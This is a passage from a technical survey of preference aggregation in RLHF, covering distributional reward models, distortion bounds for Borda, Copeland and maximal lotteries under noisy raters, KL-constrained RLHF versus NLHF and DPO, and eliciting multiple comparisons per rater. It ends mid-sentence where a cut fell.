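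Such figures are compatible with almost any explanation of why raters disagree. In the 55/45 example, two raters drawn at random agree about half the time when comparing A with B or A with C, and always when comparing B with C. Their agreement rate averages 67 percent across the three pairs, although no rater has made a mistake. Raters with identical values but noisy answers could easily produce the same rate.

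*Distributional preference learning*, the method that gives the paper by Siththaranjan and colleagues its name, tries to find out where the disagreement lies. The reward model returns a probability distribution of utilities for each response instead of a single number. In one version this is a normal distribution with mean m(x) and standard deviation s(x), and the loss when a rater prefers x to y is

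−log Φ((m(x) − m(y)) / √(s(x)² + s(y)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response on which raters are split should get a large s(x). A second version spreads probability over ten fixed utility values. From either version, the developer can compute r², the share of the total variation in utility that comes from differences between responses. The remainder, 1 − r², is the share that the method attributes to hidden context.

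For the test, Siththaranjan and colleagues needed data with a known hidden context. In the Anthropic data, raters had judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The prompts revealed which instruction applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. They then trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model on each kind of label and on the two combined.

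| Labels used for training | r², normal version | r², ten-value version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the conflict, since r² is clearly lowest for the combined labels, but their estimates of its size differ. For helpfulness alone, the estimated share of variation due to hidden context is 11 percent in one version and 37 percent in the other. The researchers created the conflict reflected in the last row's drop, so the drop is evidence that the method works, not an estimate of how much ordinary raters differ.

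The distributions can also make a reward model more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected 187 pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one. A standard reward model trained on the combined labels preferred the harmful response in 25 percent of pairs. When the researchers instead scored each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution in the ten-value version, the figure fell to 13 percent. Accuracy at predicting which response people found more helpful fell only from 68 to 66 percent. The researchers did not train a chatbot with these reward models.

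A wide distribution suggests that people may disagree, but it doesn't show how much they stand to lose. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten leaves the training loss unchanged, so the method can't recover the strength of anyone's preferences. In the 55/45 example, the normal version could match all three win rates almost exactly by giving A a slightly higher mean than B and a far wider spread. A developer who ranks by the mean would then choose A, and one who ranks by the lower end of the distribution would choose B. B, the cautious choice, is right in case one, where beginners can't use bare code, but wrong in case two, where the programmers can use only bare code.

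## What noisy comparisons reveal about strength of preference, 2011–2026

Raters sometimes pick the response they like less when their preference is weak, but almost never when they find that response useless. Inconsistent answers therefore contain some information about strength of preference, which exact rankings leave out. Given enough answers, several simple rules can use this information to keep distortion below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of responses, even when utilities are not distances. The limit rises as raters become more consistent.

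### Votes in proportion to utility

As Gölz and colleagues recount, Caragiannis and Procaccia described a simple version of this effect in 2011. In their model, each rater's utilities add up to 1, and she votes for one response at random, with probability equal to her utility for it. A response's expected share of the vote then equals its welfare, so with enough voters the response with the most votes is the one with the highest welfare.

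We can try this on the 55 programmers and 45 beginners by rescaling each rater's utilities to add up to 1. The better response then gets the most votes in both cases. In case one, where beginners can't use bare code, B (the code with a short explanation) gets 56 percent and A (the bare code) gets 29 percent. In case two, where programmers can use only bare code, A gets 69 percent.

People probably don't vote this way, but the Bradley–Terry model has a similar effect on comparisons. Suppose β = 5. In case one, a programmer values A only 0.1 more than B and picks A 62 percent of the time, while a beginner values B 1 more than A and picks A less than 1 percent of the time. A's win rate over B is 0.55 × 0.622 + 0.45 × 0.007, or about 0.35. In case two, the programmers have the stronger preferences, and A's win rate is about 0.72.

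| β | A's win rate over B in case one (B is better) | A's win rate over B in case two (A is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 34.5% | 71.6% |
| 50 | 54.6% | 55.3% |

At β = 50 the two cases look almost the same again, because a programmer who slightly prefers A picks it almost every time. In case one, A wins most comparisons once β is above about 23. At β = 0.1 the better response wins slightly more than half the comparisons in both cases. The developer would need about 10,000 answers to be reasonably sure that a 49.0 percent win rate isn't a tie, compared with about 40 at β = 5.

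### Distance costs with noisy raters

Goyal and Sarmasarkar studied noisy raters whose costs are distances in *Metric distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*. They require a rater's answers to stay the same if every distance doubles, since this change doesn't affect distortion either. The Bradley–Terry model as used above fails that test because its probabilities depend on differences. In their main example, rater i instead prefers x to y with probability

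1 / (1 + (d(i, x)/d(i, y))^θ),

where θ plays the part of β. At θ = 2, a rater picks a response that is twice as far away as its rival one time in five. At θ = 4, she does so one time in 17. To produce a full ranking, she picks her first choice with probability proportional to d^(−θ), then picks her second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. Statisticians call this the *Plackett–Luce model*.

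Noise makes a majority vote between two responses more reliable in the worst case. With exact rankings, the winner's total distance from the raters can be three times the loser's, because raters almost halfway between the two may all vote for the worse one. With noisy votes at θ = 2, raters at the halfway point split evenly. For the worse response to win half the votes, its supporters must be closer to it, which increases the better response's total distance. In the worst arrangement, 59 percent of raters are 71 percent of the way towards the worse response and the rest are at the better one. The worse response's total distance is then only 1.41 times the better one's.

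More noise is not always better under this model. With unlimited raters, the factor for two responses falls from 1.46 at θ = 1.2 to about 1.41 at θ = 2, then rises to 1.84 at θ = 4 and approaches 3 as θ grows.

With more than two responses, noise changes the order of the rules.

| Rule | Distortion with exact rankings | Distortion with noisy rankings at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 5 | at most 2 |
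| Borda | 2m − 1 | below a constant for every m |
| Plurality | 2m − 1 | about 1.21m − 1 |
| Random dictatorship | 3 | at least 1 + √(m − 1)/2 |
| Plurality Veto | 3 | grows at least as fast as the cube root of m |

Copeland's upper bound of 2 comes from a chain of two majority votes, each of which loses a factor of at most 1.41. Because the proof multiplies the two losses, the bound is loose for very consistent raters. It approaches 9 as θ grows, although Copeland guarantees 5 with exact rankings.

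Borda improves the most, but only with enough noise. When θ is above 2, its distortion grows as m^(1 − 2/θ), which is √m at θ = 4.

Random dictatorship and Plurality Veto do worse than before because they depend on first choices, which become unreliable when the list is long. Suppose every rater is one unit from a good response and ten units from each of 100 bad ones. At θ = 2, a rater picks the good response over any given bad one 99 percent of the time. But with all 101 responses on the list, her first choice is bad half the time, so random dictatorship has an expected cost 5.5 times the lowest. Copeland uses only pairwise comparisons and picks the good response.

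This example also shows a weakness of the Plackett–Luce model. It treats the rater's errors about different responses as independent, so 100 bad answers give her 100 separate chances to make a mistake. If they are rewordings of the same bad answer, a rater who recognizes one as bad will probably recognize the others too. The results for first-choice rules may therefore exaggerate how badly those rules would do with real raters. This objection applies less to Goyal and Sarmasarkar's result for Copeland, because that result requires only the probabilities for pairs.

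### Bounding the win rate with straight lines

Gölz and colleagues dropped the distance assumption and required only that utilities lie between 0 and 1. Each rater answers according to her own Bradley–Terry model, with the same β for everyone.

If a rater's chance of preferring x to y rose linearly with u(x) − u(y), the average over raters would depend only on the difference in welfare, W(x) − W(y), and the response with higher welfare would always win more than half of the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues point out that with any other relationship, win rates can't reliably identify the better response, even when there are only two. The logistic function is nearly linear for small differences but flattens for large ones, so a rater with much more at stake than others has less influence than her utilities would justify.

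Although the function is curved, it lies between straight lines. When x is better than y for a rater by an amount t, the amount by which her chance of picking x exceeds one half is

- at most (β/4)t, because the curve is never steeper than it is at zero;
- at least (σ(β) − 1/2)t, because the curve bends downwards and so lies above the line joining its values at t = 0 and t = 1.

The same limits apply in reverse when y is better. Utilities can't be negative, so we can use the steeper slope for everything that favours x and the shallower slope for everything that favours y. Averaging over raters gives the *linearisation lemma* of Gölz and colleagues:

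P(x over y) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4)W(x) − (σ(β) − 1/2)W(y).

Swapping x and y gives a matching lower limit. At β = 5 the two slopes are 1.25 and 0.493. If x wins at least half the comparisons, the left side is zero or more, so W(y) is at most 1.25/0.493 = 2.53 times W(x). For any β, this factor is

K = (β/4)/(σ(β) − 1/2) = (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

A maximal lottery wins at least half the time on average against any response, including the best one. The lemma also holds for averages over a lottery, so the lottery's distortion is at most K, however many responses there are. Gölz and colleagues show that the same argument works when training has to keep the model close to a reference policy.

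A developer doesn't need to know β to compute a maximal lottery. The value of β affects only how good the guarantee is.

### A population in which every pair ties

No rule can guarantee less than K when there are many responses and each rater answers only one comparison. Gölz and colleagues proved this with a population whose win rates are all one half.

Suppose one response is special and the others are all alike. A small group, 2.5 percent of raters, values the special response at 1 and the others at 0. The remaining 97.5 percent value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. At β = 5, a rater in the large group picks the special response over another one about 48.8 percent of the time, and a rater in the small group picks it 99.3 percent of the time, so its overall win rate is 50 percent. When neither response is the special one, every rater is equally likely to pick either.

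The special response has welfare 0.0247 and each of the others has 0.0098, a ratio of 2.53. Every answer is in effect a coin flip, so no amount of data can identify the special response. With m responses, any rule draws at least one of them with probability at most 1/m, and that one may be the special response. As m grows, the loss approaches K.

The loss in this example is smaller on short lists because a random draw is more likely to pick the special response. InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine responses, and the loss is about 1.8 with four and 2.2 with nine.

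The loss in the example is also very small. The best response has welfare of only 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a rule that misses it loses about 0.015, and a ratio can make this failure look more serious than it is. But similar ties can involve larger losses. If about 42 percent of raters value the special response at 1 and the rest value each of the others at 0.35, every win rate is still one half at β = 5. The special response has welfare of about 0.42 and the others have about 0.20, so a rule that misses it loses about 0.21.

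If each rater answers several comparisons, a rule might detect the small group from patterns in individual answers. Gölz and colleagues show that the limit of K still applies to any rule that chooses a *Condorcet loser* (a response that loses to every other by majority) with probability at most 1/m. To show this, they make the special response slightly less popular, so that it loses every majority vote. Borda and maximal lotteries both meet this condition.

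### Borda and Copeland

With exact rankings, Borda and Copeland had infinite distortion in the sorting-function example, where pseudocode was everyone's second choice but nearly worthless. They avoid this problem when raters are noisy. If β = 5 and each rater's utilities are 0.994, 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001, pseudocode wins only 34 percent of its comparisons with each program, down from two thirds with exact rankings. A rater who needs the Python version almost always picks it over pseudocode, while the other two raters hardly care and choose almost at random. If the utilities are instead 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, pseudocode is the best response and wins 78 percent, so Borda and Copeland choose well in both cases.

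This matters for RLHF because an unrestricted reward model ranks responses by Borda score. Gölz and colleagues proved that Borda's distortion is at most K², which is 6.42 at β = 5. The proof uses the lemma twice, along with W(μ), the average welfare of the responses the developer draws for comparison.

1. The Borda winner wins at least half its comparisons on average, so W(μ) is at most K times the winner's welfare.
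2. The winner's Borda score is at least as high as the best response's, so the best response's welfare is at most K times the winner's plus (K − 1) times W(μ).

Substituting the first result into the second gives K².

Borda can also do worse than a maximal lottery. Gölz and colleagues use three responses, x, y and z, to prove this. With β = 5, one version has these groups:

| Share of raters | Utility of x | Utility of y | Utility of z |
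|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.58 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.9% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 95.6% | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

With suitably precise values, y ties with both x and z. A tiny increase in the last group's utility for z makes z beat y. If almost every comparison is against y, z has the highest Borda score, although x has about 3.48 times z's welfare. In direct comparisons, x beats z about 50.9 percent of the time, but raters almost never see that pair. As β grows, the loss in such examples approaches β, twice the loss of a maximal lottery.

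Gölz and colleagues apply the same limits to the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. At β = 5, the top-ranked model could give users less than a third of the average benefit that another listed model would. They also warn that the Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often. If the choice of one model in a pair depends on the other, the loss could be unbounded.

### What changed in February 2026

Gölz and colleagues showed that Borda's distortion lies between about β and order β². Alipour and Goyal largely closed this gap by proving that the distortion is at most 2K, or 5.07 at β = 5. They also proved the same upper bound for Copeland.

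Under the Copeland rule, let a be the winner and b the best response. If b beats a, there must be some response y that loses to a but at least ties with b. Each of these two results allows a loss of a factor of K, so simply chaining them would allow a loss of K². Alipour and Goyal showed that the two losses add instead of multiplying, by comparing a and b with an imaginary response that is worth 0 to everyone.

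1. Against y, a's win rate is higher than the worthless response's by at most (β/4)W(a).
2. Against y, b's win rate is higher than the worthless response's by at least (σ(β) − 1/2)(W(b) − W(y)).
3. Since a wins at least half its comparisons with y and b wins at most half, the first amount is at least as large as the second. It follows that W(b) − W(y) ≤ K · W(a).
4. Since a beats y, the lemma also gives W(y) ≤ K · W(a).

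Adding the last two results gives W(b) ≤ 2K · W(a). For Borda, the same steps work with the average opponent in place of y.

The older limit of K² is still the better one when K is below 2, which means β below about 3.8. Taking the lower of the two limits gives these ranges:

| β | Chance of picking the worst possible response over the best | Maximal lottery | Borda: at least | Borda: at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
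| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 3.48 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 10.00 |
| 50 | almost 0 | 25.0 | 47.2 | 50.0 |

Copeland's worst case also approaches β as β grows. In Alipour and Goyal's example, three responses form a majority cycle with one win each, and a fixed tie-breaking order selects the worst of them. Copeland doesn't use the size of the majorities, so its scores don't show which response is weakest. Training on true majority labels turns Borda into Copeland, so a developer who does this gets the same guarantee as Borda for general utilities. With distance costs, however, Copeland is usually the safer of the two.

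Choosing a single response increases distortion here too. Alipour and Goyal proved that for large β, any rule that returns one response using only majority results, or win rates rounded to a fixed precision, has distortion of at least about 0.625β. A maximal lottery achieves about 0.5β. Nobody knows the best possible guarantee for a single response when the rule can use complete rankings.

Plurality now does far worse than Borda and Copeland, although it had the best order of growth for a single response under unit-sum utilities and exact rankings. Suppose β = 5 and 1.35 percent of raters care only about x, while everyone else values the other 999 responses at 1 and x at 0. Raters who want x put it first only 13 percent of the time because the list is so long. But x gets about 1.7 first places per thousand raters, compared with 1.0 for each of the other responses, so it wins with about 1/73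 of the welfare of any other response. It would win only 2 percent of pairwise comparisons.

Random dictatorship can lose a factor of almost m, the number of responses, when β is large. For Plurality Veto and Pruned Plurality Veto, Alipour and Goyal prove a loss of at least (β ln m)/6 over a wide range of conditions. With β = 10 and a million responses, this lower bound is about 23, compared with a loss of at most 10 for Borda and Copeland. The earlier guarantees for the two veto rules assumed exact rankings.

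These results are a strong reason to prefer pairwise rules to first-choice rules when raters are noisy and lists are long. They also counter the complaint that distortion ranks plurality above methods that voting theorists consider better. The new limits for Borda and Copeland also apply to unit-sum utilities, because utilities that add up to 1 each lie between 0 and 1.

### Why consistent raters make the guarantee worse

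As β approaches 0, K approaches 1, and win rates identify the best response perfectly if the developer has unlimited data. As β grows, K grows roughly as β/2, because slight and strong preferences both start to produce almost certain answers. In the limit, raters give exact rankings and there is no finite guarantee.

The meaning of β depends on the range of utilities. A rater's answers depend only on β multiplied by the difference in utility, so utilities from 0 to 10 with β = 0.5 give the same answers as utilities from 0 to 1 with β = 5. The important quantity is how reliably a rater can tell the worst possible response from the best. Gölz and colleagues suggest that a rater might get this wrong 1 percent of the time, which implies β = 4.60 and a guarantee of 2.34 for a maximal lottery. With one mistake in a thousand the guarantee is about 3.5, and with one in a million it is about 6.9.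 The guarantee worsens so slowly as the error rate falls that the developer doesn't need a very accurate estimate of that rate.

The guarantee is a ratio of welfares, but raters in this model respond to differences. Alipour and Goyal acknowledge that this makes the measure unstable, because a response with a tiny fraction of another's welfare can still win almost half the comparisons if both have welfare near zero. Distance-based models avoid this mismatch by making raters' answers depend on ratios of distances, but they have to assume the triangle inequality.

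### One β for everyone

The assumption that all raters share one β is harder to defend. Suppose half the raters have β = 10 and value x at 0.5 and y at 0.3, and the other half have β = 1 and value x at 0 and y at 1. Then x wins 57 percent of the comparisons, although y has 2.6 times its welfare. If both groups had the same β, either 1 or 10, y would win. The mild preference of the raters with β = 10 outweighs the strong preference of the others because they choose the response they prefer more reliably.

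The lemma still holds if β varies between known limits, but we must take the steeper slope from the highest β and the shallower slope from the lowest. With β between 1 and 10, the guarantee for a maximal lottery weakens to 10.8, compared with 5.0 when everyone has β = 10. If some raters answer almost at random, the guarantee becomes very weak.

A shared β in effect replaces the unit-sum assumption as the way to compare utility between people. Under this model, two raters who waver equally often between the same two responses must care equally about the difference. That seems reasonable when they waver because the responses are almost equally good for them, but less so when an important difference is hard to see. A subtle bug may make a program useless, yet raters who can't spot it will split almost evenly between the broken version and a working one. The win rate then reflects how hard the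 bug is to find, and a rule that treats it as a measure of strength of preference will give the bug almost no weight.

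## Staying close to a reference model, 2025–2026

The guarantees for noisy raters assume an aggregation rule can return any response on its list. Developers who train on a reward model usually have less freedom because they keep the new policy close to the reference policy. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) keeps the guarantee of a maximal lottery under this restriction. RLHF can do far worse than the limits for Borda, but only when the responses raters compare differ greatly from those the reference policy produces.

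### The KL budget and a fairer benchmark

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives two reasons for the restriction. It keeps training stable, and it prevents over-optimization, in which the policy drifts towards responses that the reward model scores highly but people don't like.

The KL divergence of a policy π from the reference policy π_ref is the sum of π(x) log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) over all responses x. A policy that always gives the same response has a divergence of log(1/p), where p is the reference policy's probability for that response. If the divergence can be at most 1, training can make a response certain only if the reference policy already gives it at least about 37 percent of the time. Under the same limit, training can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million response to only about 9.5 percent.

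In *Lecture 10* of his course on training language models, Lambert says that the first project to apply RLHF to language models chose a target divergence and kept adjusting the penalty to reach it. This is close to the theorists' fixed budget. Developers later moved to a small constant penalty, and by 2026 some had dropped it, including the teams behind GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Lambert links this change partly to rewards that a program can verify, such as whether code runs, because they are harder to over-optimize than a reward model.

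Even without a penalty, reinforcement learning can't move a model to every possible policy. It strengthens responses that the model samples, so it can hardly strengthen one that the model never produces. Lambert also cites evidence that, among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find those closest to the original model.

A measure of welfare loss should take this limit into account. If the best response is out of reach within the budget, every training method will miss it, regardless of how it aggregates preferences. Gölz and colleagues therefore compare the trained policy with the best policy within the same budget, and take the worst case over reference policies, budgets and populations of raters.

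They also show that a policy trained with a penalty is optimal for a budget equal to its own divergence from the reference policy. Guarantees for budgets therefore carry over to penalties, but they compare the policy only with policies that stay at least as close to the reference. With a very heavy penalty, such a guarantee means little, since a policy that doesn't move from the reference at all is compared only with itself.

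### NLHF and its guarantee

Munos and colleagues proposed NLHF partly to serve people with different preferences. It uses the game behind maximal lotteries, but each player chooses a policy instead of a single response, and the policy must stay within the KL limit. The NLHF policy is the one with the highest win rate against its strongest permitted opponent. With one prompt, a finite list of responses and no KL limit, this policy is a maximal lottery.

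Gölz and colleagues prove its guarantee the same way as for a maximal lottery. N denotes the NLHF policy, and π* denotes the policy with the highest welfare within the budget.

1. Both players choose from the same set of policies, so the expected margin at equilibrium is zero, and N wins at least half the time on average against every permitted policy.
2. One of those permitted policies is π*, so P(N over π*) ≥ 1/2.
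3. The linear bound on win rates from the previous section then gives W(π*) ≤ K · W(N), with the same K as before.

The distortion of NLHF is therefore at most K, the same limit as for a maximal lottery with no budget.

The proof works for any reference policy, any budget and any comparison distribution. It requires the set of permitted policies to be closed and *convex* (any mixture of two permitted policies is also permitted). Developers could therefore replace the KL divergence with another suitable measure, such as the χ² divergence, and keep the guarantee.

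### How RLHF can choose badly within the budget

Without a KL limit, the outcome of RLHF depends only on which response the reward model ranks highest. A limit may prevent the policy from reaching that response, and the outcome then depends on how the reward model ranks the others.

Gölz and colleagues use three kinds of response to show how badly this can go. Suppose a prompt asks for a program, and 97.5 percent of raters use Python while 2.5 percent use Fortran. The responses being compared come from a strong model that nearly always writes a complete Python program. The developer's reference model almost never does. Its responses are split about evenly between unfinished Python sketches and complete Fortran programs.

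| Response | Utility for Python users | Utility for Fortran users | Welfare | Share of responses drawn for comparison | Reference probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python program | 1 | 0 | 0.975 | 99.8% | almost 0 |
| Python sketch | 0.2 | 0 | 0.195 | 0.1% | about 50% |
| Fortran program | 0 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.1% | about 50% |

If the Python program cannot be chosen, the choice is between the sketch and the Fortran program. The sketch has 7.8 times the welfare of the Fortran program, and at β = 5 it wins 71 percent of their direct comparisons. But raters see that pair only about twice in a million comparisons. Almost all of the reward model's information about either response comes from comparisons with the Python program, which both nearly always lose.

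- The sketch wins 3.0 percent of the time. Python users pick it over the complete program 1.8 percent of the time. Fortran users, who can use neither, pick it half the time.
- The Fortran program wins 3.1 percent of the time. Python users pick it only 0.7 percent of the time, but Fortran users pick it 99.3 percent of the time.

Because the logistic function flattens for large differences in utility, the sketch's small value to almost everyone raises its win rate against the complete Python program by only about 1.1 percentage points. The strong preference of a few Fortran users raises the Fortran program's win rate by 1.2 points, which gives it the higher reward. A budget of 1 is enough to make either response certain, so RLHF trains the model to write Fortran, which 97.5 percent of raters can't use.

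The bounds on Borda's distortion do not apply here because they concern only the response with the highest score. With no KL limit, RLHF would choose the Python program, which is the best response. NLHF avoids the mistake even with the limit. If neither player can choose the Python program, the game is between the sketch and the Fortran program, and the sketch wins.

The loss grows exponentially with β. As raters become more consistent, the Python users' slight preference for the sketch over the Fortran program has less effect on comparisons with the complete program, so a smaller group of Fortran users can outweigh it. If the sketch is worth 1/β to Python users and the Fortran group is as small as the example allows, the loss is about e^β/(3.4β).

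| β | NLHF: at most | RLHF with no KL limit: at most | RLHF in this example, with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.53 | 5.07 | about 8.7 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 10.0 | about 640 |
| 15 | 7.50 | 15.0 | about 63,000 |

### Why direct preference optimization has the same problem

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. When a rater prefers x to y, the loss is

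−log σ(λ log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) − λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y))),

where λ controls how far the policy moves from the reference. If we write r(x) for λ log(π(x)/π_ref(x)), this becomes −log σ(r(x) − r(y)), which is exactly the loss for fitting a reward model. DPO therefore finds the same rewards as RLHF and gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(x)e^(r(x)/λ). RLHF with a penalty of strength λ leads to the same formula, so its loss in the Fortran example carries over to DPO.

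This argument assumes that training reaches the exact minimum and that the model can represent any set of probabilities. Real training meets neither condition fully, so DPO and RLHF can give different results. But switching to DPO doesn't necessarily improve the result, and it doesn't correct the rewards that the comparisons imply.

### When the two responses in a pair are not independent

In the Fortran example, the developer draws the two responses in each pair independently. Gölz and colleagues also prove that RLHF's loss has no finite limit, whatever the value of β, if the choice of one response can depend on the other. Their proof uses a chain of responses and three equally large groups of raters. At β = 5 it begins like this:

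| Response | Utility for group 1 | Utility for group 2 | Utility for group 3 | Welfare | Win rate against the previous response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 | – |
| 2 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.325 | 50.9% |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.305 | 52.3% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.265 | 55.0% |

Each new response is worthless to the group that valued the previous one most. Each of the other two groups gains a little less than half of what that group loses, so welfare falls. The new response still wins most comparisons with the previous one, because two moderate gains affect the win rate more than one large loss. As the chain gets longer, welfare approaches zero.

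If raters almost always compare neighboring responses in the chain, the reward model gives each response a higher reward than the one before, so the last gets the highest. Response 1 would beat response 4 in 56 percent of direct comparisons, but raters rarely see that pair. Relaxing the KL limit doesn't help, because the proof already covers the case where every policy is allowed.

### The 2026 reply

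Both failures depend on which pairs raters see. Gölz and colleagues left open how large RLHF's loss can be when the comparison distribution μ equals the reference policy. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question and explains when the exponential loss in the earlier paper occurs. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

Oko and colleagues analyze RLHF with clipped rewards, where the developer cuts off extreme rewards at a fixed limit. They measure the mismatch between μ and the reference policy by B, an upper bound on the log ratio of the probabilities the two give to a response. In what they call a representative regime of KL penalties, the distortion is Θ̃(βB), meaning that it grows in proportion to βB, apart from logarithmic factors. When μ and the reference policy match exactly, the distortion is of order β, which is within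 a constant factor of the best that any method can guarantee.

The two papers are consistent because the exponential example requires a very large B. In the proof, the Python program is out of reach because its reference probability is very small, which makes B greater than 2e^β (about 300 at β = 5 and 44,000 at β = 10). A loss proportional to B can therefore be exponential in β.

RLHF does much better in the same example when the mismatch is less extreme. Suppose the budget is 1 and the reference policy writes the Python program once in a million responses, which makes B about 14. RLHF then uses most of the budget to make the Python program more likely, and the loss is about 1.2. The loss reaches 4 only when the reference probability is around 10^(−100), which makes B about 230.

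A B of 230 may be more realistic than it looks. Language models write text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and the log ratio for a response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. If the model that wrote the comparison data gives each token 1.65 times the probability that the reference model does, the log ratio for a 500-token response is about 250. But the reference model may often write an equally good answer in different words. The two texts are equivalent for a rater's purposes, so B can overstate the mismatch that matters.

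The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the RLHF model in the matched case as "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model", which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. With many responses and one comparison per rater, even the best possible guarantee allows a loss of a factor of 2.53 at β = 5, and RLHF's guarantee is worse by a constant.

The reply is still a good defense of RLHF against the claim that disagreement among raters is enough to cause an exponential loss, but it is weaker for projects that train on comparisons of another model's responses. NLHF's guarantee covers both cases if the developer knows the win rates.

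### Where comparison pairs should come from

A developer's simplest precaution is to draw both responses in every pair independently from the reference policy. In the Fortran example, raters would then mostly see the sketch beside the Fortran program, and the sketch would get the higher reward. Reusing a data set of other models' responses removes this protection, as does keeping old comparisons after the reference policy has changed.

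It helps to also show raters better responses than the reference policy can write if training can eventually teach the model to produce them, perhaps over several rounds. But in a single round with a tight budget, these comparisons can make the rewards less accurate for the responses the model will give. Collecting new comparisons in each round would avoid this, but it costs more.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) gives a separate theoretical result in favor of drawing comparisons from the reference policy. It measures regret by the response that the learned reward ranks first, and shows that RLHF can bring expected regret below any small ε with a number of comparisons proportional to log(1/ε). Reducing regret from 0.01 to 0.0001 would only about double the data needed. But the proof assumes that the best response has a clear lead and that one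 reward function correctly describes raters' answers, so it doesn't cover raters who want different things.

Leaderboards that pool comparisons, such as Chatbot Arena, face the problem of dependent pairs even though they have no reference policy. If a leaderboard mostly matched each new model against the current leader, a series of models could rise to the top, each narrowly preferred to the one before, while their average usefulness to users fell. This follows from the chain example, but Gölz and colleagues did not observe it on the Arena. They leave open whether the Copeland rule or maximal lotteries would make rankings more reliable.

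An operator could draw the two models in each pair independently, which would restore the limits on Borda's distortion, but many comparisons would then involve old or weak models that few people care about. Publishing the win rate for every pair would be an easier safeguard, because readers could check whether the top model also beats models from several generations earlier.

### Using NLHF on language models

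NLHF's guarantee doesn't depend on the comparison distribution, but the amount of data NLHF needs does. In the Fortran example, the choice depends on a pair that makes up two in a million comparisons, so a developer would need about 50 million comparisons to see it 100 times. In Gölz and colleagues' bound for finite data, when each rater answers one comparison, the main error term is inversely proportional to both the square root of the number of raters and the probability of the rarest response.

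In practice, a developer would train a *preference model* to predict which of two responses raters prefer, and use its predictions for pairs that raters haven't compared. If the model was trained on almost no comparisons between sketches and Fortran programs, its prediction for that pair may be wrong, and NLHF can then choose as badly as RLHF. The proof doesn't cover this error, because it treats each prompt separately and assumes the win rates converge to their true values.

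Finding the equilibrium is also harder for a language model than for a short list of responses. With a short list and no KL limit, linear programming can solve the game exactly. For open-ended text, Halpern and colleagues describe training by *self-play*, in which the policy learns to beat responses generated by its own successive versions. Several recent training methods work this way.

Self-play needs more computation for each judgement than RLHF does. A reward model scores each response once, so 100 responses need 100 scores, but comparing every pair of them takes 4,950 comparisons. A developer can compare a random sample of pairs instead, but this makes training noisier. The opponent also changes as the policy improves, whereas the reward function in RLHF stays fixed during training.

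Gölz and colleagues and Halpern and colleagues argue for NLHF from proofs about the exact equilibrium, not from measurements of trained language models. The proofs don't establish how close self-play gets to that equilibrium, or whether users would notice the difference. For a developer who can draw comparisons from the reference policy, the theoretical improvement is at most a constant factor, which may not justify the extra cost. The theoretical advantage is largest when the comparisons come from another model, but such data are also the most likely to lack the win rates NLHF needs.

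## Asking each rater for more than one comparison, 2019–2026

The question raters are asked affects welfare loss as much as the aggregation rule does. When each rater compares only one pair of responses, a developer can't distinguish raters who have no preferences from raters split between strong, opposite preferences, no matter how many answer. Asking each rater for a second comparison, a choice among three responses, or a rough indication of how strong their preference is can reveal the difference. Each of these methods requires an assumption that makes different raters' answers comparable.

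### What one comparison per rater hides

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, give a one-line proof that different populations of raters can produce the same win rates. They assume that a rater's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features and that she answers according to the Bradley–Terry model. If half the raters have certain weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, every pair of responses has a win rate of (σ(z) + σ(−z))/2 = 1/2, where z is the difference in utility between the two responses for the first group. Raters who are indifferent between all responses also produce win rates of 1/2.

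Forcing a choice adds to the confusion because a rater who finds two responses equally good, or both unacceptable, still has to pick one. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement in pairwise data comes from lasting differences between raters, answers that a forced choice hides, or both.

One comparison per rater can identify the response with the highest average utility under some models but not others. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that average utility can't be learned from anonymous comparisons when preferences differ. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove that one comparison per rater is enough if we also assume that every rater's preferences have the same overall strength (the squares of her feature weights add up to 1) and that the developer can find a pair of responses that differ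 in any chosen combination of features.

Under those assumptions, the trade-offs raters accept show how strong their preferences are. Suppose 55 percent of raters give a weight of 0.1 to each extra page and 0.995 to each point of accuracy, while the other 45 percent give −1 to each page and ignore accuracy. If two responses differ only in length, the longer one wins by 55 to 45. But the majority will give up a page for about a tenth of a point of accuracy, and the minority will reject an extra page however much accuracy comes with it. The developer can learn both facts by asking different raters about different trade-offs, with only one question per rater. The average weights are −0.395 for a page and 0.547 for a point of accuracy, so the shorter of two equally accurate responses has higher welfare.

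To estimate these averages, the developer shows each rater a pair whose feature differences form a random direction q. With d features,

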